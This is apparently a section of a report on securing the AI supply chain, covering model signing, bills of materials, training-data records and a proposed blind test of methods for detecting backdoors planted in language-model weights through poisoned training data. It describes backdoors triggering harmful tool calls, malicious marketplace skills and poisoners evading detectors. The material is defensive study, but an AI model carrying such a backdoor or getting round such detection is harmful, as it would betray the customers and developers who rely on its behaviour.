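To sign a model, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of its files and signs the hash with a private key. Customers use the matching public key to check that they have the same files. This exposes a substituted or altered model, as long as the attacker doesn't have the private key. But if a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents and then signs the result, the signature will still be valid, because it shows only where the model came from, not how it behaves.

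Signatures on ordinary software have the same limit, but a reviewer can also read the software's source code and sometimes rebuild the program to check that it matches the published version. Retraining a large model for comparison would be extremely expensive, and it wouldn't expose poisoned data because the second model would learn the same backdoor.

Signing is still useful for tracing add-ons. If a marketplace discovers one malicious skill, a reliable link to its publisher helps it find the publisher's other malicious skills. Koc and colleagues describe a signing step in ClawHub's checking process, but it was still only a proposal when they collected their data at the end of May 2026. NVIDIA describes a similar process for skills, in which scanning and review come before signing. The signature would then also show that a skill had passed those checks, though the checkers could have made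 mistakes.

A bill of materials can record which model an application uses, the hashes of its files, the model it was adapted from, and the datasets used in each stage of training. Lai and Spring already call for some of this information, as does the ETSI standard. The records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If investigators learn that a website hosted poisoned pages in a particular month, developers can find the models trained on that month's copy of the site, and customers can find the products that use those models.

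Training-data records can help identify affected models only if they are detailed enough. An entry such as "public web data" would satisfy a simple form but wouldn't help anyone identify an affected model. Even a complete list of documents wouldn't show which ones were poisoned. The fix would also be harder than replacing a library, because removing a document from the dataset doesn't remove what an existing model learned from it.

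Companies therefore have good reason to sign models and keep these records, but neither practice justifies giving a model more access. A permission rule outside the model limits what a backdoor can do, just as it limits a successful prompt injection.

### A test with hidden triggers

Supply-chain checks could cover weights if someone developed a way to detect backdoors without knowing their triggers. To test such a method fairly, one team would plant backdoors in some models and leave others clean. The models would be close in size to commercial ones, and the team would poison them at different stages and then apply realistic safety training. The planted behaviours should include harmful tool calls as well as gibberish. A second team would receive the models, and in some trials the training data, without being told which models were poisoned or what to look for.

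The poisoners would also need to know the detection method in advance and try to evade it, since detectors for prompt injection looked much better before anyone tried to evade them. The results would have to include false alarms, because a company choosing a model couldn't use a method that rejected most clean ones. If detection still worked under those conditions as models grew, scanning the weights could become a routine check before import. If poisoners kept creating backdoors that it missed, customers would have to rely on the developer's control of its data and on limits to what the model can do.
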